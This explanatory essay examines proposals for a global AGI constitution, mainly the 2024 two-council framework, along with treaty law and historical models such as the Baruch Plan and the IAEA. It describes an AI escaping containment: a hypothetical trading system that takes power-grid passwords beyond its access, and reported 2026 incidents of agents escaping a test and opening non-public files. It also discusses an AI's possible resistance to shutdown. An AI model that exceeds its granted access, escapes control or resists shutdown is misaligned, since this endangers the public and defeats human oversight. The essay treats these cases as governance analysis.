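# Designing a Global Constitution for Artificial General Intelligence

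## What a global constitution for AGI would be

A global constitution for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a proposed charter under which states, and in some versions other parties, would create international bodies to govern AGI and set limits on those bodies' powers. AGI means artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. No such charter exists, and no group of governments has publicly opened negotiations on one. *Participatory Framework for a Global AGI Constitution* (Smitsman, Goertzel and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a draft. It proposes a Governance Council for AGI and an Ethics Council to advise it. Its four authors head private organisations, and two private foundations paid for the work.

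The proposals start from the problem that a company could build AGI in one country and the consequences, whether a new weapon, an accident or a sudden shift in economic power, could fall on all the others. The company answers only to the law of the places where it operates, and no worldwide body has authority to inspect its systems or halt a release. Stanger (2026) gives a recent example in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*. In April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, declined to release its most capable model to the public and offered it to some 50 vetted partners. Stanger grants that this may have been the responsible course, but objects that one private firm decided alone, with no treaty mechanism or public deliberation. Governments have begun to review powerful models before release, but without giving other countries a say. An American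 executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme that gives the US government up to 30 days of early access, and China's internet regulator examines models before they reach the public.

A charter's coverage would depend on its definition of AGI, and authors define the term differently. Smitsman and colleagues describe AGI as a future stage of AI that can generalise "significantly beyond what it has been explicitly trained or programmed to do", and note that people also use the term informally for roughly human-level intelligence. A system might well take on many tasks that nobody trained it for but do most of them worse than a competent person, which would make it AGI under the first definition but not the second. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans in nearly all fields. Smitsman and colleagues call it hypothetical and expect it to arise when AGI systems build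 smarter successors. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) concerns only this later stage, systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI", so an agency based on its proposal might not cover the first human-level systems.

### How a treaty creates an international body

States make international rules for themselves by treaty, because no parliament can legislate for all of them. Negotiators agree on a text, and governments sign it, which signals support but usually does not yet bind them. Each state then consents to be bound, normally by ratifying the treaty, after whatever approval its own law requires. The treaty enters into force when it meets a condition in its text, often a minimum number of ratifications, and then binds the states that have consented.

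Many treaties also set up an organisation, and most of these organisations have the same three parts. An assembly of all the members meets every year or every few years to set the budget and broad policy. A smaller council supervises the work between those meetings, and a permanent secretariat carries it out. In the World Health Organization (WHO) these are the World Health Assembly, the Executive Board and the staff under the Director-General. Such an organisation has only the powers its members gave it in the treaty.

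Consent also limits which states the arrangement can bind. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. Under Article 35, a third state takes on an obligation only if it expressly accepts it in writing. A parallel rule covers treaties to which international organisations are parties. *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a commentary on that rule, reports that the drafters hardly debated the principle and argued mostly over its consequences and exceptions.

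A treaty binds only the states that join it, which is a serious limit for AGI because so few countries host the leading developers. Suppose 190 of the 193 members of the United Nations ratified an AGI charter, but the three holdouts hosted every company able to build AGI. The charter would bind 98 per cent of UN members but would not govern the training of any AGI system. Members could still put economic pressure on the holdouts by keeping their products out of member markets or refusing to sell them equipment, but the charter would give members no legal authority over them. Even within member states, an ordinary treaty binds companies only indirectly. It obliges the state, which must then pass and enforce laws that bind the companies on its territory.

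### Two legal meanings of "constitution"

The founding treaties of the WHO, the International Labour Organization (ILO) and UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, are each titled "Constitution". Here the word means the treaty that sets up the organisation. Each treaty sets out the organisation's organs, membership rules and amendment procedure, and binds the states that joined. None makes the organisation a government over its members. The WHO, for example, has no court that can strike down a national health law.

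*Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (Hutchins, Borgese and colleagues, 1948) uses "constitution" in a much stronger sense. It sets out a "Federal Republic of the World" to which the nations would surrender their arms. Sovereignty would rest with the people of the world, who would elect a Federal Convention with about one delegate per million inhabitants. The Convention would elect a President and a Council of 99 members, 81 of them from nine world regions. Article 1 lists the world government's powers, which include making laws to keep the peace that bind individuals as well as communities. Article 2 reserves to the states any powers that the text neither grants to the world government nor denies to the states. Article 28 prohibits laws that, for instance, discriminate by race or permit unfair trials. Any individual could challenge a law itself, and a Supreme Court could declare it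 void if it conflicted with Article 28.

An amendment would need a two-thirds vote in each of the Council, a 60-judge Grand Tribunal and the Federal Convention. National governments would have no vote on it. A state also could not simply leave, because the republic was to be "indivisible and one".

The WHO has both organs and amendment rules, so these features do not distinguish the two meanings. The stronger kind of constitution differs because it ranks above other law, it applies directly to individuals, and a court can enforce it against governments, including the world government. Rexford Tugwell, one of the drafters, made the same distinction in a discussion included in the Center for the Study of the Great Ideas' *The Making of World Government* (2023). He said the United Nations was "simply periodic meetings among entirely sovereign nations".

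The AGI proposals fall between the two. In October 2023 the campaigner Guerreschi, in *Towards an Open Transnational Constituent Assembly for AI and Digital Communications*, called for an assembly to meet in Geneva for two months in 2025. He took the idea partly from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who, according to Guerreschi, had called for something like the American Constitutional Convention of 1787. A convention is the method of the stronger tradition, but this one was to produce three intergovernmental organisations: a shared AI laboratory, a safety body to enforce a worldwide ban on hazardous AI, and a body to certify secure computer systems. Neither the United States nor China would take part unless both accepted. Legally, this looks like treaty-making with a more democratic drafting process.

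Smitsman and colleagues' proposal is harder to classify. Much of their language belongs to higher law. Their constitution "should mandate" the Governance Council, could give it powers to intervene against dangerous AGI, and could establish "in law and practice" that AGI and its benefits are a global commons, a resource that people hold and look after together. They also raise the possibility of a specialised "Constitutional Court". But elsewhere they ask for "principles and guidelines, not rigid rules", and they describe the document as a living compass. They name no states as parties and set no condition for entry into force. They leave for later discussion whether an AGI constitution needs voting, formal adoption or only signature endorsements.

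The legal force of a global constitution for AGI depends on how it is adopted. If it is only endorsed, it is a declaration, and a government or company that ignores it breaks no law. If states adopt and ratify it, it is a treaty and binds those states. If it is put to a global vote, someone would have to decide who can vote, and states would still need to take some legal action before the result could override their laws. The method of adoption also affects the Governance Council's powers of intervention. If the constitution were only endorsed, the council could ask a laboratory to shut down a system, but the laboratory could refuse. The 2024 framework currently states principles and outlines institutions, and it would become a constitution in a legal sense only if governments chose to make it one.

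### Company documents and technical architecture

AI companies and their critics also use the word "constitution" for things that are not agreements among states. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, as a detailed account of the company's intentions for the values and conduct of its Claude models. Anthropic also uses the document in training. They explain that the title refers to what "constitutes" Claude, in the way that a person's constitution is that person's basic nature, and not to a rigid legal code. The document does resemble higher law in that it takes precedence over any other instruction or guideline that conflicts with it, but only within Anthropic's handling of its own models. Anthropic wrote the text and expects to revise it, no state is a party to it, and it places no duty on any other developer.

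Stanger uses the word in yet another sense, arguing that the technical design of AI systems already works as a constitution because it determines who holds power over whom. The same firm trains the model, owns the machines it runs on, and changes the terms of access as it pleases, while users cannot take their accumulated history to a competitor. She mostly proposes design changes: proof of identity for access to the most dangerous capabilities, privacy that outsiders can verify, control by many local institutions such as public libraries, and the right to leave with one's data. Her claim is about who holds power now, and a person could accept all of it and still think a treaty on AGI unnecessary or unworkable. It still matters to drafters, because a charter that regulated only the release of models would not change the ownership and access terms that concern her.

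### Earlier attempts to govern a dangerous technology

The idea of a world charter for a single technology goes back to the atomic bomb. On 14 June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. His speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all atomic activity dangerous to world security, and license and inspect the rest. Ownership was meant to make inspection easier. If only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, inspectors could treat any such plant in other hands as a violation without having to work out what its owners intended. The Authority was also to lead the world in atomic research, since Baruch thought it could not otherwise recognise misuse.

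Baruch wanted punishment to be swift, but under the United Nations Charter any of the five great powers could block it, so he demanded that no veto protect a state that broke its promises on atomic energy. Under his plan, a charter would set the stages by which control took effect, and the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system was working.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered within days. He proposed an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and to destroy the existing ones, the American diplomat Smith (1946) reported by telegram. The United States wanted controls in place before it disarmed, which the Soviet Union saw as a way to preserve the American monopoly. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes archival documents that show the Soviet position shifting somewhat in November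 1946. Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection that month, but inside the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In December the Commission voted ten to none for a report that contained Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

Guerreschi draws hope from the episode because two rival powers at least proposed radical plans when the danger seemed great enough. The Soviet record is less encouraging, and suggests that better drafting would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up.

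The Chicago constitution came out of the same alarm. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation recounts that professors at the University of Chicago, where much of the theoretical work behind the bomb was done, persuaded the university's president, Robert Hutchins, that the university should now study adequate world institutions. A committee was working by November 1945 and published its draft in 1948. The draft provoked much discussion, but no second draft followed.

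OpenAI's 2023 proposal is far more modest than either. Altman and two colleagues suggested "something like an IAEA", the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear activities. An international authority could inspect systems above some threshold of capability or computing power, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Unlike Baruch's Authority, it would own nothing. It would not cover projects below the threshold, and individual countries would still decide questions such as what an AI may say. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily at first, and national governments could follow.

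The IAEA shows the limits of such an agency. A state that joins by consent can usually also leave, and Quartz pointed out that North Korea joined the IAEA in 1974 and left in 1994. Quartz also noted that in 2019 the agency's then director general spoke of trouble keeping up with inspections as budgets shrank and nuclear technology spread.

### What a drafter has to decide

Anyone who sits down to write an AGI constitution has to settle at least these questions:

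- Whether there should be one charter at all. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, favour many legitimate centres of oversight over a single chokepoint, and they write of "public constitutions" in the plural.
- What legal form the text takes, which states must ratify it before it enters into force, and what follows if a country with leading developers stays out.
- Which systems it covers and how anyone would check. Baruch expected the line between dangerous and harmless work to move, and wanted constant re-examination of it.
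- Who sits on the governing council, how votes count, and whether any member has a veto.
- Whether the ethics body can only advise or can also delay or stop a decision.
- How the public takes part. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds of AI systems, and admitted that it did not yet know how to design the mechanism.
- Who may act in an emergency, on whose approval and for how long. The Chicago drafters required two-thirds of both the Council and the Grand Tribunal to declare one, for at most six months at a time.
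- Who can overrule the councils, and how the parties can change the charter once AI has outgrown it.

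## The two-council framework of 2024

The framework that Smitsman and colleagues published in 2024 touches on most of these questions but settles few. They wrote it for whoever might later draft a constitution, which they repeatedly call "eventual". In their sample articles, however, they take the position that people should build AGI, hold it in common, have two councils watch over it, and take part in decisions about it through blockchain systems. A blockchain is a shared database, copied across many computers, whose past entries are very hard to alter.

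### Origin

Anneloes Smitsman founded and runs the EARTHwise Centre, which works on sustainability, education and governance. Ben Goertzel founded and runs SingularityNET, which builds decentralised AI, meaning AI that runs across a network of independent computers with no single owner in control. Mariana Bozesan is president of the AQAL Foundation and of the investment company AQAL Capital, and Laura George founded the Oracle Institute. The SingularityNET Foundation and the AQAL Foundation, each tied to one of the authors, paid for the work.

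The order of the articles comes from the EARTHwise Compass, a method that Smitsman took from an earlier document, the EARTHwise Constitution for a Planetary Civilization. A group using the Compass agrees first on a vision, then on a purpose, principles, "wisdoms", values, guidelines and commitments. Articles 1 to 7 follow those steps. Institutions appear only at the sixth step, among the guidelines, and no step deals with which states join, how the text becomes law or who pays. This may partly explain why the framework has little detail on those points. Smitsman (2021), in *Learning from Living Systems*, had already argued for a wider meaning of "constitution", based on how living systems organise themselves.

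The draft was on the agenda at the Beneficial AGI Summit in Panama City, which the AI companies SingularityNET and TrueAGI organised from 27 February to 1 March 2024. The Millennium Project's announcement, *Beneficial AGI Summit & Unconference* (2023), listed "Constitution & Governance Framework" first among the key themes. According to *From AGI to BGI* (Wood and Angelica, 2024), Smitsman reported on the draft's progress at the summit. Wood is an adviser to SingularityNET. The version she presented opened with a promise of "common good governance" for benevolent, safe and responsible AGI. The preamble of the published version also commits its signatories to "responsibly parent AGI" and to honour its potential to become sentient life with rights of its own.

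Goertzel's keynote in Panama helps explain why so much of the framework is about decentralisation. He wanted faster progress towards beneficial AGI, defences against its dangers, and control spread widely so that no autocrat or small group of companies could dominate it. Wood and Angelica found that participants liked the words "defend" and "decentralize" but were very unsure what they implied. Goertzel and Smitsman also wrote a companion document, *BGI Principles and Practices*, which grew out of the framework and informed the summit's discussions.

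Little seems to have followed in 2025 and 2026. SingularityNET held another summit in Istanbul in October 2025, and the event page for the *Beneficial AGI Summit & Unconference 2025* listed "Participatory Governance Frameworks for AGI" among its topics. Mindplex's *Beneficial AGI Summit 2025* (2025), one viewer's account of some sessions he watched online, mentions neither the constitution nor the two councils. It describes BGI Nexus, a SingularityNET community effort to guide AGI ethically, and a debate between advocates of caution and of bold development. The balance between those two attitudes was among the framework's open questions a year earlier.

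The four authors do not appear to have issued a second version of the framework, called a drafting conference or named a government that supports it. In AQAL Group's *Embracing the future and a call for action*, Bozesan invites decision-makers to help create the constitution but gives no date or procedure. EARTHwise has developed a card game that Playing for the Planet's *EARTHwise* describes as a platform for training benevolent AI. The futurist Jerome Glenn, whom the authors thank for his input, has worked on AGI governance separately from the framework. The Millennium Project noted that he went to Istanbul to report on the state of AGI governance at the United Nations. In Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he complained that neither the UN's resolutions on AI nor existing AI laws dealt with AGI.

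### What the articles contain

The framework has a preamble and nine articles in two parts. Part 1 gives the constitutional principles, and Part 2 sketches how people could implement a constitution with blockchain technology.

| Article | Subject | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vision | A future in which people and artificial minds thrive together |
| 2 | Purpose | AGI as a means to a wiser humanity and to new forms of mind |
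| 3 | Evolutionary principles | 3 principles about the nature of the universe |
| 4 | Guiding wisdoms | 5, such as discernment, uncertainty and compassion |
| 5 | Foundational values | 8, such as benevolence, integrity and curiosity |
| 6 | Governance guidelines | 13, including the two councils |
| 7 | Stewardship commitments | 16, in four groups |
| 8 | Governance capabilities | 5 uses of blockchain technology |
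| 9 | Operation | 12 protocols |

Article 1 is written as if from a future in which humanity has ended poverty and war. Article 2 gives AGI two purposes: to help humanity mature enough to solve its problems, and to "seed and nurture" new kinds of benevolent life and mind. Endorsing Article 2 would mean accepting that people should build AGI, partly for the sake of the minds that might result, so a government that wanted to prohibit AGI could hardly sign.

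The principles in Article 3 are claims about the universe, for example that it evolves through "increasing embodied complexity and deepening evolutionary coherence". Courts can usually ignore the lofty language that often opens national constitutions, but these principles would be harder to ignore because later provisions depend on them. The Ethics Council would review the effects of AGI against the principles, and one of the conditions for emergency action is that a system has violated them. Someone would have to decide what it means for a computer system to violate a principle of wholeness or coherence.

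Articles 6 and 7 are more concrete. Besides the councils, Article 6 covers audits for bias, research on how AGI affects elections, training for lawyers, and wide access to AGI's benefits. It also recommends combining the precautionary principle, defined as avoiding major, unprecedented steps until people are highly certain that they will do no harm, with the proactionary principle, defined as taking bold steps while weighing the risks of action against those of inaction. The two principles can lead to opposite decisions about the same AGI project, and the framework does not specify which should take precedence. It is firmer on weapons. Article 6.6.2 calls for diplomacy to stop the militarisation of AI through "binding international agreements", and Article 7 adds a commitment to demilitarise AI and to make policies on the matter public.

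Article 8 lists what the technology should do. Public records on a blockchain would show how AGI systems were designed and how they perform. Members would vote through decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote with digital tokens. Smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out agreed rules automatically, would raise an alert when a developer breached a safety protocol. The technology should also keep permanent records of liability and provide a way to update the rules.

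Article 9 contains twelve protocols, each with a purpose, specifications and implementation notes. Five cover how people make decisions together: consensus, voting, reputation, disputes and identity. Four cover oversight: transparency, the wider impact of AGI, engaging affected groups, and preparing for a "singularity", a burst of technical progress too fast for people to follow. Two cover sentience and the development of consciousness, and the last covers using AGI to repair the environment.

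Several of these choices match Smitsman and colleagues' own work. Part 2 assumes that blockchain is the right tool, and they don't compare it with ordinary elections, public registers or courts. SingularityNET could become a supplier to the system as well as a developer under its supervision. Article 7.11 would commit signatories to develop AGI with evolutionary algorithms, which improve programs by variation and selection. Hyperon, the AGI project that Goertzel promoted in Istanbul, combines such algorithms with neural networks and logical reasoning, according to Mindplex. The consciousness protocol builds on the philosopher Ken Wilber's Integral Theory, and AQAL is Wilber's abbreviation for his model. People usually recommend what they know and believe in, so none of this makes the proposals wrong. But a charter for the whole world would need a better reason to favour one technical approach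 or one philosopher, and a drafter could remove these provisions without changing the two councils.

### The councils and the public

Article 6.1 says that a constitution "should mandate" a Global AGI Governance Council. Its members would be chosen through a transparent democratic process and would represent different kinds of expertise, wisdom traditions and "global stakeholders", including people who speak for the Earth's ecosystems. The council would oversee AGI worldwide, in line with international law on human rights, sustainability and security, and would supervise the decentralised bodies that carry out its policies. Its representation should be both global and decentralised, so that neither side holds too much power.

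Article 6.1.4 contains the strongest power in the framework. The council "can be mandated" to intervene if there is a clear and imminent threat to public safety or critical infrastructure, or if an AGI's behaviour shows an "intentional violation" of international human rights and freedoms. The second condition would be hard to apply because investigators would have to establish what an AI system intended, and researchers have no accepted way to do this. It also treats the AGI as the violator, whereas human rights treaties mainly place duties on states.

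The wording for the Ethics Council in Article 6.2 is weaker. A constitution "can mandate" it, so a drafter could follow the framework closely and still leave it out. It would have three tasks:

- To identify risks early and advise on them, so that someone can order a suitable intervention.
- To bring in ethical views from different disciplines and cultures, including indigenous knowledge and research on the limits of the Earth's ecosystems.
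- To review the effects of AGI against the constitution's principles, human rights and scientific standards for sustainable development.

The Ethics Council advises or reviews in each task, and Article 6.2 gives it no power to stop a decision. Under Part 2, it also advises on emergency interventions and supports mediators in disputes.

Article 6.3 provides for public participation in two ways. People would take part in collective decisions through "decentralized participatory mechanisms", including blockchain, and the councils would have diverse members, with places for indigenous and marginalised communities and for the wider group of participants. The paper does not explain how the two connect. For example, Article 6 does not specify whose decision would stand if a million participants voted to pause a project and the Governance Council disagreed.

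### A suspected threat to a power grid

A hypothetical case shows how the parts would work together. A company in country A runs an AI system that trades electricity for clients in several countries. Engineers at the grid operator in country B discover that the system has obtained passwords that nobody gave it, for the software that controls the grid's main switches. The power is still on, and the company believes the system picked up the passwords by accident while searching for price data, but the engineers fear a blackout.

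Someone first has to tell the councils about the incident. Smart contracts would send alerts about breaches of protocol, but these blockchain programs can react only to data they are given, and the evidence here is in the grid operator's own logs. The transparency protocol includes procedures for reporting flaws that auditors discover, but no rule requires the company to report an incident or gives outsiders such as the grid operator a right to complain.

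The company may then deny that its system is AGI. The framework's definition requires AGI to generalise "significantly beyond" its training, but includes no test for "significantly". Systems that fall just short are called "proto-AGI", a category that depends on whether "at least" some experts see signs of general intelligence. An expert for the company could argue that the trading system falls short of AGI, while an expert for country B could argue that it qualifies. The framework names nobody to decide between them, and does not specify whether the Governance Council may act while the question is open.

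Suppose everyone accepts that the system is AGI. The Ethics Council must then assess the risk, and would want the system's activity records and perhaps access to the system itself. The transparency protocol provides for regular independent audits by "reputable organizations", but the next one might be months away, and no provision lets either council demand records from an unwilling company or send inspectors into a data centre. If the company refuses, the Ethics Council must base its advice on what the grid operator can show it. The framework also sets no deadline for this advice and has no rule on whether the Governance Council must wait for it.

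The next step is the decision to intervene, for which the framework has two different tests. Article 6.1.4 requires only a clear and imminent threat to critical infrastructure. The emergency protocol in Article 9.1 describes intervention as a last resort where AGI behaviour "causes severe harm and violates the principles" of the constitution. The system in this case has not harmed anyone yet, so the council might act at once under the first test but would have to wait for severe harm under the second. Reading Article 6.1.4 as the source of the power and Article 9.1 as the procedure for using it would not resolve the conflict, because the council would then have no procedure for acting early, when it could still prevent a disaster.

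Even under the first test, the members might disagree. If the Ethics Council estimated a 20 per cent chance of a deliberate blackout within a week, some members would see an imminent threat to hospitals and others an unproven suspicion. No article sets a standard of proof or gives the company a hearing. The councils also have no voting rule, and the choice of rule could change the result. Suppose the Governance Council has 15 members, and eight vote to intervene, five vote against and two are absent. The motion passes if it needs a majority of all members, but fails if it needs two-thirds of those voting, which would be nine votes.

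If the council votes to intervene, someone has to carry out the decision. Article 9.1 requires approval by several keyholders but does not specify who they are or how many must agree, and the framework never lists the measures that count as an intervention. The most specific sanctions are digital. The supervising bodies could withdraw a participant's verified identity or, after repeated violations, its reputation tokens. This might hurt a company that depended on the platform, but it would not take the passwords away from the company's system. Stopping the system would mean cutting its network access or switching off machines in country A. The council would need help from the company or that country's government to do this, and no article obliges the government to help.

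Afterwards the company might claim that the council had ruined a harmless business. The dispute protocol provides for mediation and, in complex cases, a final ruling by human adjudicators. Article 7.5 also mentions cooperation with the International Court of Justice, but only states can bring cases there, so the company would need country A to act for it. The framework sets no rule on how long an intervention may last, who can permit a restart, or who pays if the council was wrong. Clients in other countries who lost their trading service have no stated claim against anyone.

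### Provisions a drafter would have to add

The case passes over some gaps that would appear earlier, when states tried to set the councils up. Together with the missing inspectors and the missing test for AGI, a drafter would have to supply at least these:

- The number of seats on each council, the length of terms, and a way to remove a member. "Transparent democratic process" does not determine whether governments, parliaments, token holders or the general public choose the members.
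- Voting rules inside the councils. The voting protocol concerns the wider body of participants, and the authors do not say whether council members would use it as well.
- A budget. No state or company has a duty to pay, and the framework does not estimate what the councils, audits and digital platforms would cost.
- The parties and the condition for entry into force.
- A general procedure for amendment. The singularity protocol calls for plans on how the constitution would change after a singularity, but the parties might need to correct a mistake in the second year.

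Unlike the 2024 framework, the Chicago draft of 1948 fixed seats, elections and majorities, so a critic can calculate who could outvote whom. The framework's omissions can be defended on the grounds that it is an early document by private individuals and that negotiators would fill in such details, but the Chicago draft was also a preliminary text by a private group. Its precision was not enough to persuade any government to adopt it.

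### The authors' case for leaving rules out

Smitsman and colleagues would probably reply that such criticism misunderstands what kind of document they wrote. They offer a process and guidelines for future discussion, and they describe even the preamble as an example to elaborate on. The omissions look deliberate. According to Great Transition Stories' *Anneloes Smitsman*, Smitsman has a master's degree in law from Leiden University, so she would know what a treaty normally contains.

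Another reason they prefer principles to rigid rules is that AGI does not yet exist in the form they expect, and rules written for one kind of system may fit the next one badly. A threshold that sensibly separated dangerous from harmless systems in 2024 could have become useless by 2026. They therefore want modular protocols that people can replace quickly and revise in light of audits and public feedback. They also want the public to participate, and the public would have less to decide if four people fixed the seats and votes in advance.

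These are good arguments against writing technical thresholds into a founding text, but they do not apply equally to everything the paper omits. A rule that eight of fifteen members may order an intervention does not become obsolete when AI improves. Flexible principles make such rules more necessary, because when a text leaves much to judgement, the outcome depends on who judges. A guide to a process should also describe the process, but this one does not specify who would convene the drafters, who could attend, how the meeting would choose between rival texts or when it would end.

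They are open about much of this uncertainty. The framework closes with 24 topics for discussion, most phrased as questions, and several concern central parts of the design. How can the oversight body avoid becoming "a doorway for abuse of power"? Who chooses the experts for a possible Constitutional Court, and what could that court decide? Should some factors behind a person's reputation score stay private to prevent manipulation, or does accountability require full openness? How would anyone separate the effects of AGI from those of other technologies and economic trends?

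About a third of the 24 topics concern sentience, consciousness or the rights of artificial minds. None covers the size of the councils, their budget or the powers of inspectors, so a group that worked through them all would still not have a text that a council could operate under.

### Restraining a system and "parenting" it

The power grid case becomes harder if some people believe the trading system is sentient. Smitsman and colleagues use "sentience" to mean self-aware consciousness expressed through feeling or perception. They treat consciousness as a fundamental feature of reality that does not come only from brains, but acknowledge that scientists and philosophers still debate whether it can arise in AGI.

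For systems that might be sentient, the framework recommends "parenting, rather than attempting to control or exploit" them. Researchers would raise such systems in "safe AGI nurseries", respect their potential dignity and rights, and restrict experiments that might harm them. The sentience protocol calls for neuroscientists, philosophers, AI experts and "wisdom keepers" to review systems more intensively as the systems become more complex. It also advises against strict thresholds for sentience, which makes sense while there is no reliable test, because a fixed threshold could exclude a being that feels or include a program that only imitates feeling.

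The same framework gives the Governance Council power to intervene against dangerous AGI, and the consciousness protocol allows researchers to end a project that becomes a serious threat. Article 6.12.2 acknowledges the conflict and calls for ethical standards to weigh immediately disabling or containing a possibly harmful superintelligence against letting a new intelligence evolve, but the framework does not propose any. Ordinary caution does not resolve the conflict either, because it favours switching off a system that might be dangerous and also favours treating a system that might be able to suffer as if it could.

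Parenting is an imperfect model for resolving the conflict. A parent who pulls a child out of the road is neither exploiting the child nor denying its rights, but parents can do this because they are stronger and know more about traffic. A superintelligence would be stronger and know more than the people trying to restrain it, so they would probably have to act before it could resist, when the evidence of danger was also weakest. Children also eventually stop needing permission, and the framework does not say when an AGI would reach that point or what powers people would keep over it afterwards.

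The framework's open questions include two example laws. The first would give a sentient entity the right to think, learn, own property and not be harmed or destroyed. The second would give it the right to do anything that does not conflict with the first. Read literally, these laws could protect the trading system. If the system is sentient, deleting it would violate the first law. Under the second, it could perhaps keep the passwords, because holding them harms nobody until it uses them. The laws are meant only to illustrate a question, but they show how a general right for artificial minds could block an early intervention.

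A company facing a shutdown order could exploit this by claiming that its system showed signs of sentience and demanding a full review. The paper lists who would make the final decision on sentience as an open question, and until a constitution answers it, the Governance Council could not quickly dismiss even a weak claim. The system itself might also have a say, because the identity protocol provides for the verification of "potential AI/AGI actors" as well as humans. The paper does not settle whether a verified AGI could vote.

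Concern for artificial minds also affects the councils' purpose. Article 6.13 counts the use of AGI "solely for the benefit of humans" as misuse, and one of the open questions is whether a focus on human values would prevent AGI from finding better ways to support the planet. A council with that mandate could not always put human safety ahead of the interests of AGI or the planet. Many governments would probably refuse to give such a council emergency powers over their infrastructure.

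A drafter could reduce the conflict with a rule that separates stopping a system from destroying it. In an emergency, the Governance Council could order a company to cut a system's network access and halt it while keeping a complete copy. The Ethics Council could then examine the claim of sentience without the threat of a blackout, and nobody could delete the copy until it had finished. The framework does not rule this out. Someone might still steal the copy of a dangerous system and run it elsewhere. And if the system really is sentient, nobody knows whether months of suspension would harm it or whether it would experience nothing.

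## Deciding whether one constitution is the right instrument

The gaps in the 2024 framework are worth filling only if a single constitution is a good way to govern AGI. Other authors prefer an agency with one technical job, a treaty that bans superintelligence, an AGI project owned by several governments, AGI companies with shareholders worldwide, or a set of separate bodies with overlapping tasks. A drafter could combine some of these, because a constitution, an agency or a ban sets rules for developers, while a joint project or a widely held company changes who owns the developer. For example, an international inspectorate could supervise either kind of owner.

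### The case for a broad constitution

Smitsman and colleagues argue that AGI calls for a "radically different approach" from the rules for today's narrower systems. They expect AGI to affect war, climate, inequality and pandemics all at once. They also regard it as a common good, so they think humanity as a whole should share its benefits and control over it. They would combine expert oversight "where essential" with decentralised participation in the decisions that affect everyone.

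The best argument for one broad constitution is that decisions about AGI affect one another. A safety body that halts a system also cuts off everyone who depends on it, and a body that widens access to AGI may put a dangerous capability in more hands. Under separate treaties on safety and access, each body could undo the other's work, whereas a single council would have to weigh safety against access. The council would still need to know which aim comes first in an emergency, and the 2024 framework does not rank human safety, the planet and the interests of artificial minds.

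Yu proposes a much thinner constitution in *Building trust in AI through a new global governance framework*, published on the World Economic Forum's website in November 2025. It would set common principles on safety, transparency and ethics, and create a World Council for Cooperative Intelligence to oversee them. Yu heads the Continuum Institute, which researches AI governance, and the article gives his own views, not the Forum's.

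Yu's case is mainly economic. The European Union, the United States and China regulate AI in different ways, and he thinks the resulting mistrust holds back investment and use. He proposes that all countries share a core of technical standards, to which each could add its own rules for fields such as health or defence. The council would check and harmonise standards from existing bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) rather than write its own from scratch. Yu compares the scheme to a World Trade Organization (WTO) for algorithms.

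As evidence, Yu cites early research finding that Italy's 2023 ban on a major AI service may have led exposed firms to underperform by about 9 per cent. This suggests that firms suffer when they lose a useful service, but it does not show that differences between national rules caused the loss. Yu's second layer might well allow Italy to impose the same ban again.

Many governments could accept Yu's constitution because it requires so little of them, but for the same reason it offers little protection against dangerous AGI. It would fully respect national security prerogatives, so a government could call a secret AGI project a security matter and stay within the rules.

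### Agencies with a single job

An agency modelled on the IAEA, as OpenAI suggested in 2023, would have inspectors and a short list of duties. Governments could agree to inspections while still disagreeing about who should profit from AGI or whether machines can feel.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a milder model. In late 1944 delegates from more than 50 countries met in Chicago to agree rules for postwar air travel. The Americans wanted open competition, which would favour their large aircraft industry, and the British wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. The delegates never resolved that dispute, and governments later traded landing rights in bilateral deals. But their technical subcommittees agreed on weather reports, air traffic control and pilot licences, and the resulting convention created ICAO. Its standards now fill 19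 annexes, and national regulators apply and enforce them.

An ICAO for AI would separate safety from commerce in the same way. Governments would agree on how to test a model and how to report an accident, and would leave export controls and chip access to other negotiations. In aviation, pilots, airlines and manufacturers can also report near misses without fear that a court will use the report against them, although regulators still punish gross negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. AI laboratories might disclose more of their failures under a similar rule.

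The comparison with aviation fails on enforcement. An airline needs permission to land abroad, so a country that ignores the common rules puts its foreign routes at risk. A developer needs no foreign permission to train a system, and the system can do damage abroad before anyone sells it. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes two such cases from 2026. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a government health statistics portal. Both incidents happened during testing, so an agency that certified only finished products could not have prevented them. Preventing them would require authority over training and testing, which is closer to the IAEA model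 and harder for governments to accept.

### The case for a ban

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, thinks any agency that allows supervised development of superintelligence has already conceded too much. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act before another warning shot. He had argued in the magazine Persuasion that June that engineers grow AI systems from huge amounts of data without being able to explain how they work, and that research on controlling these systems is falling behind their abilities. Even if one laboratory learned to build a safe superintelligence, he argued, nothing would stop a rival company or country from building an unsafe one. Miotti concludes that states should prohibit the development of superintelligence, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have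 drafted an agreement to do so.

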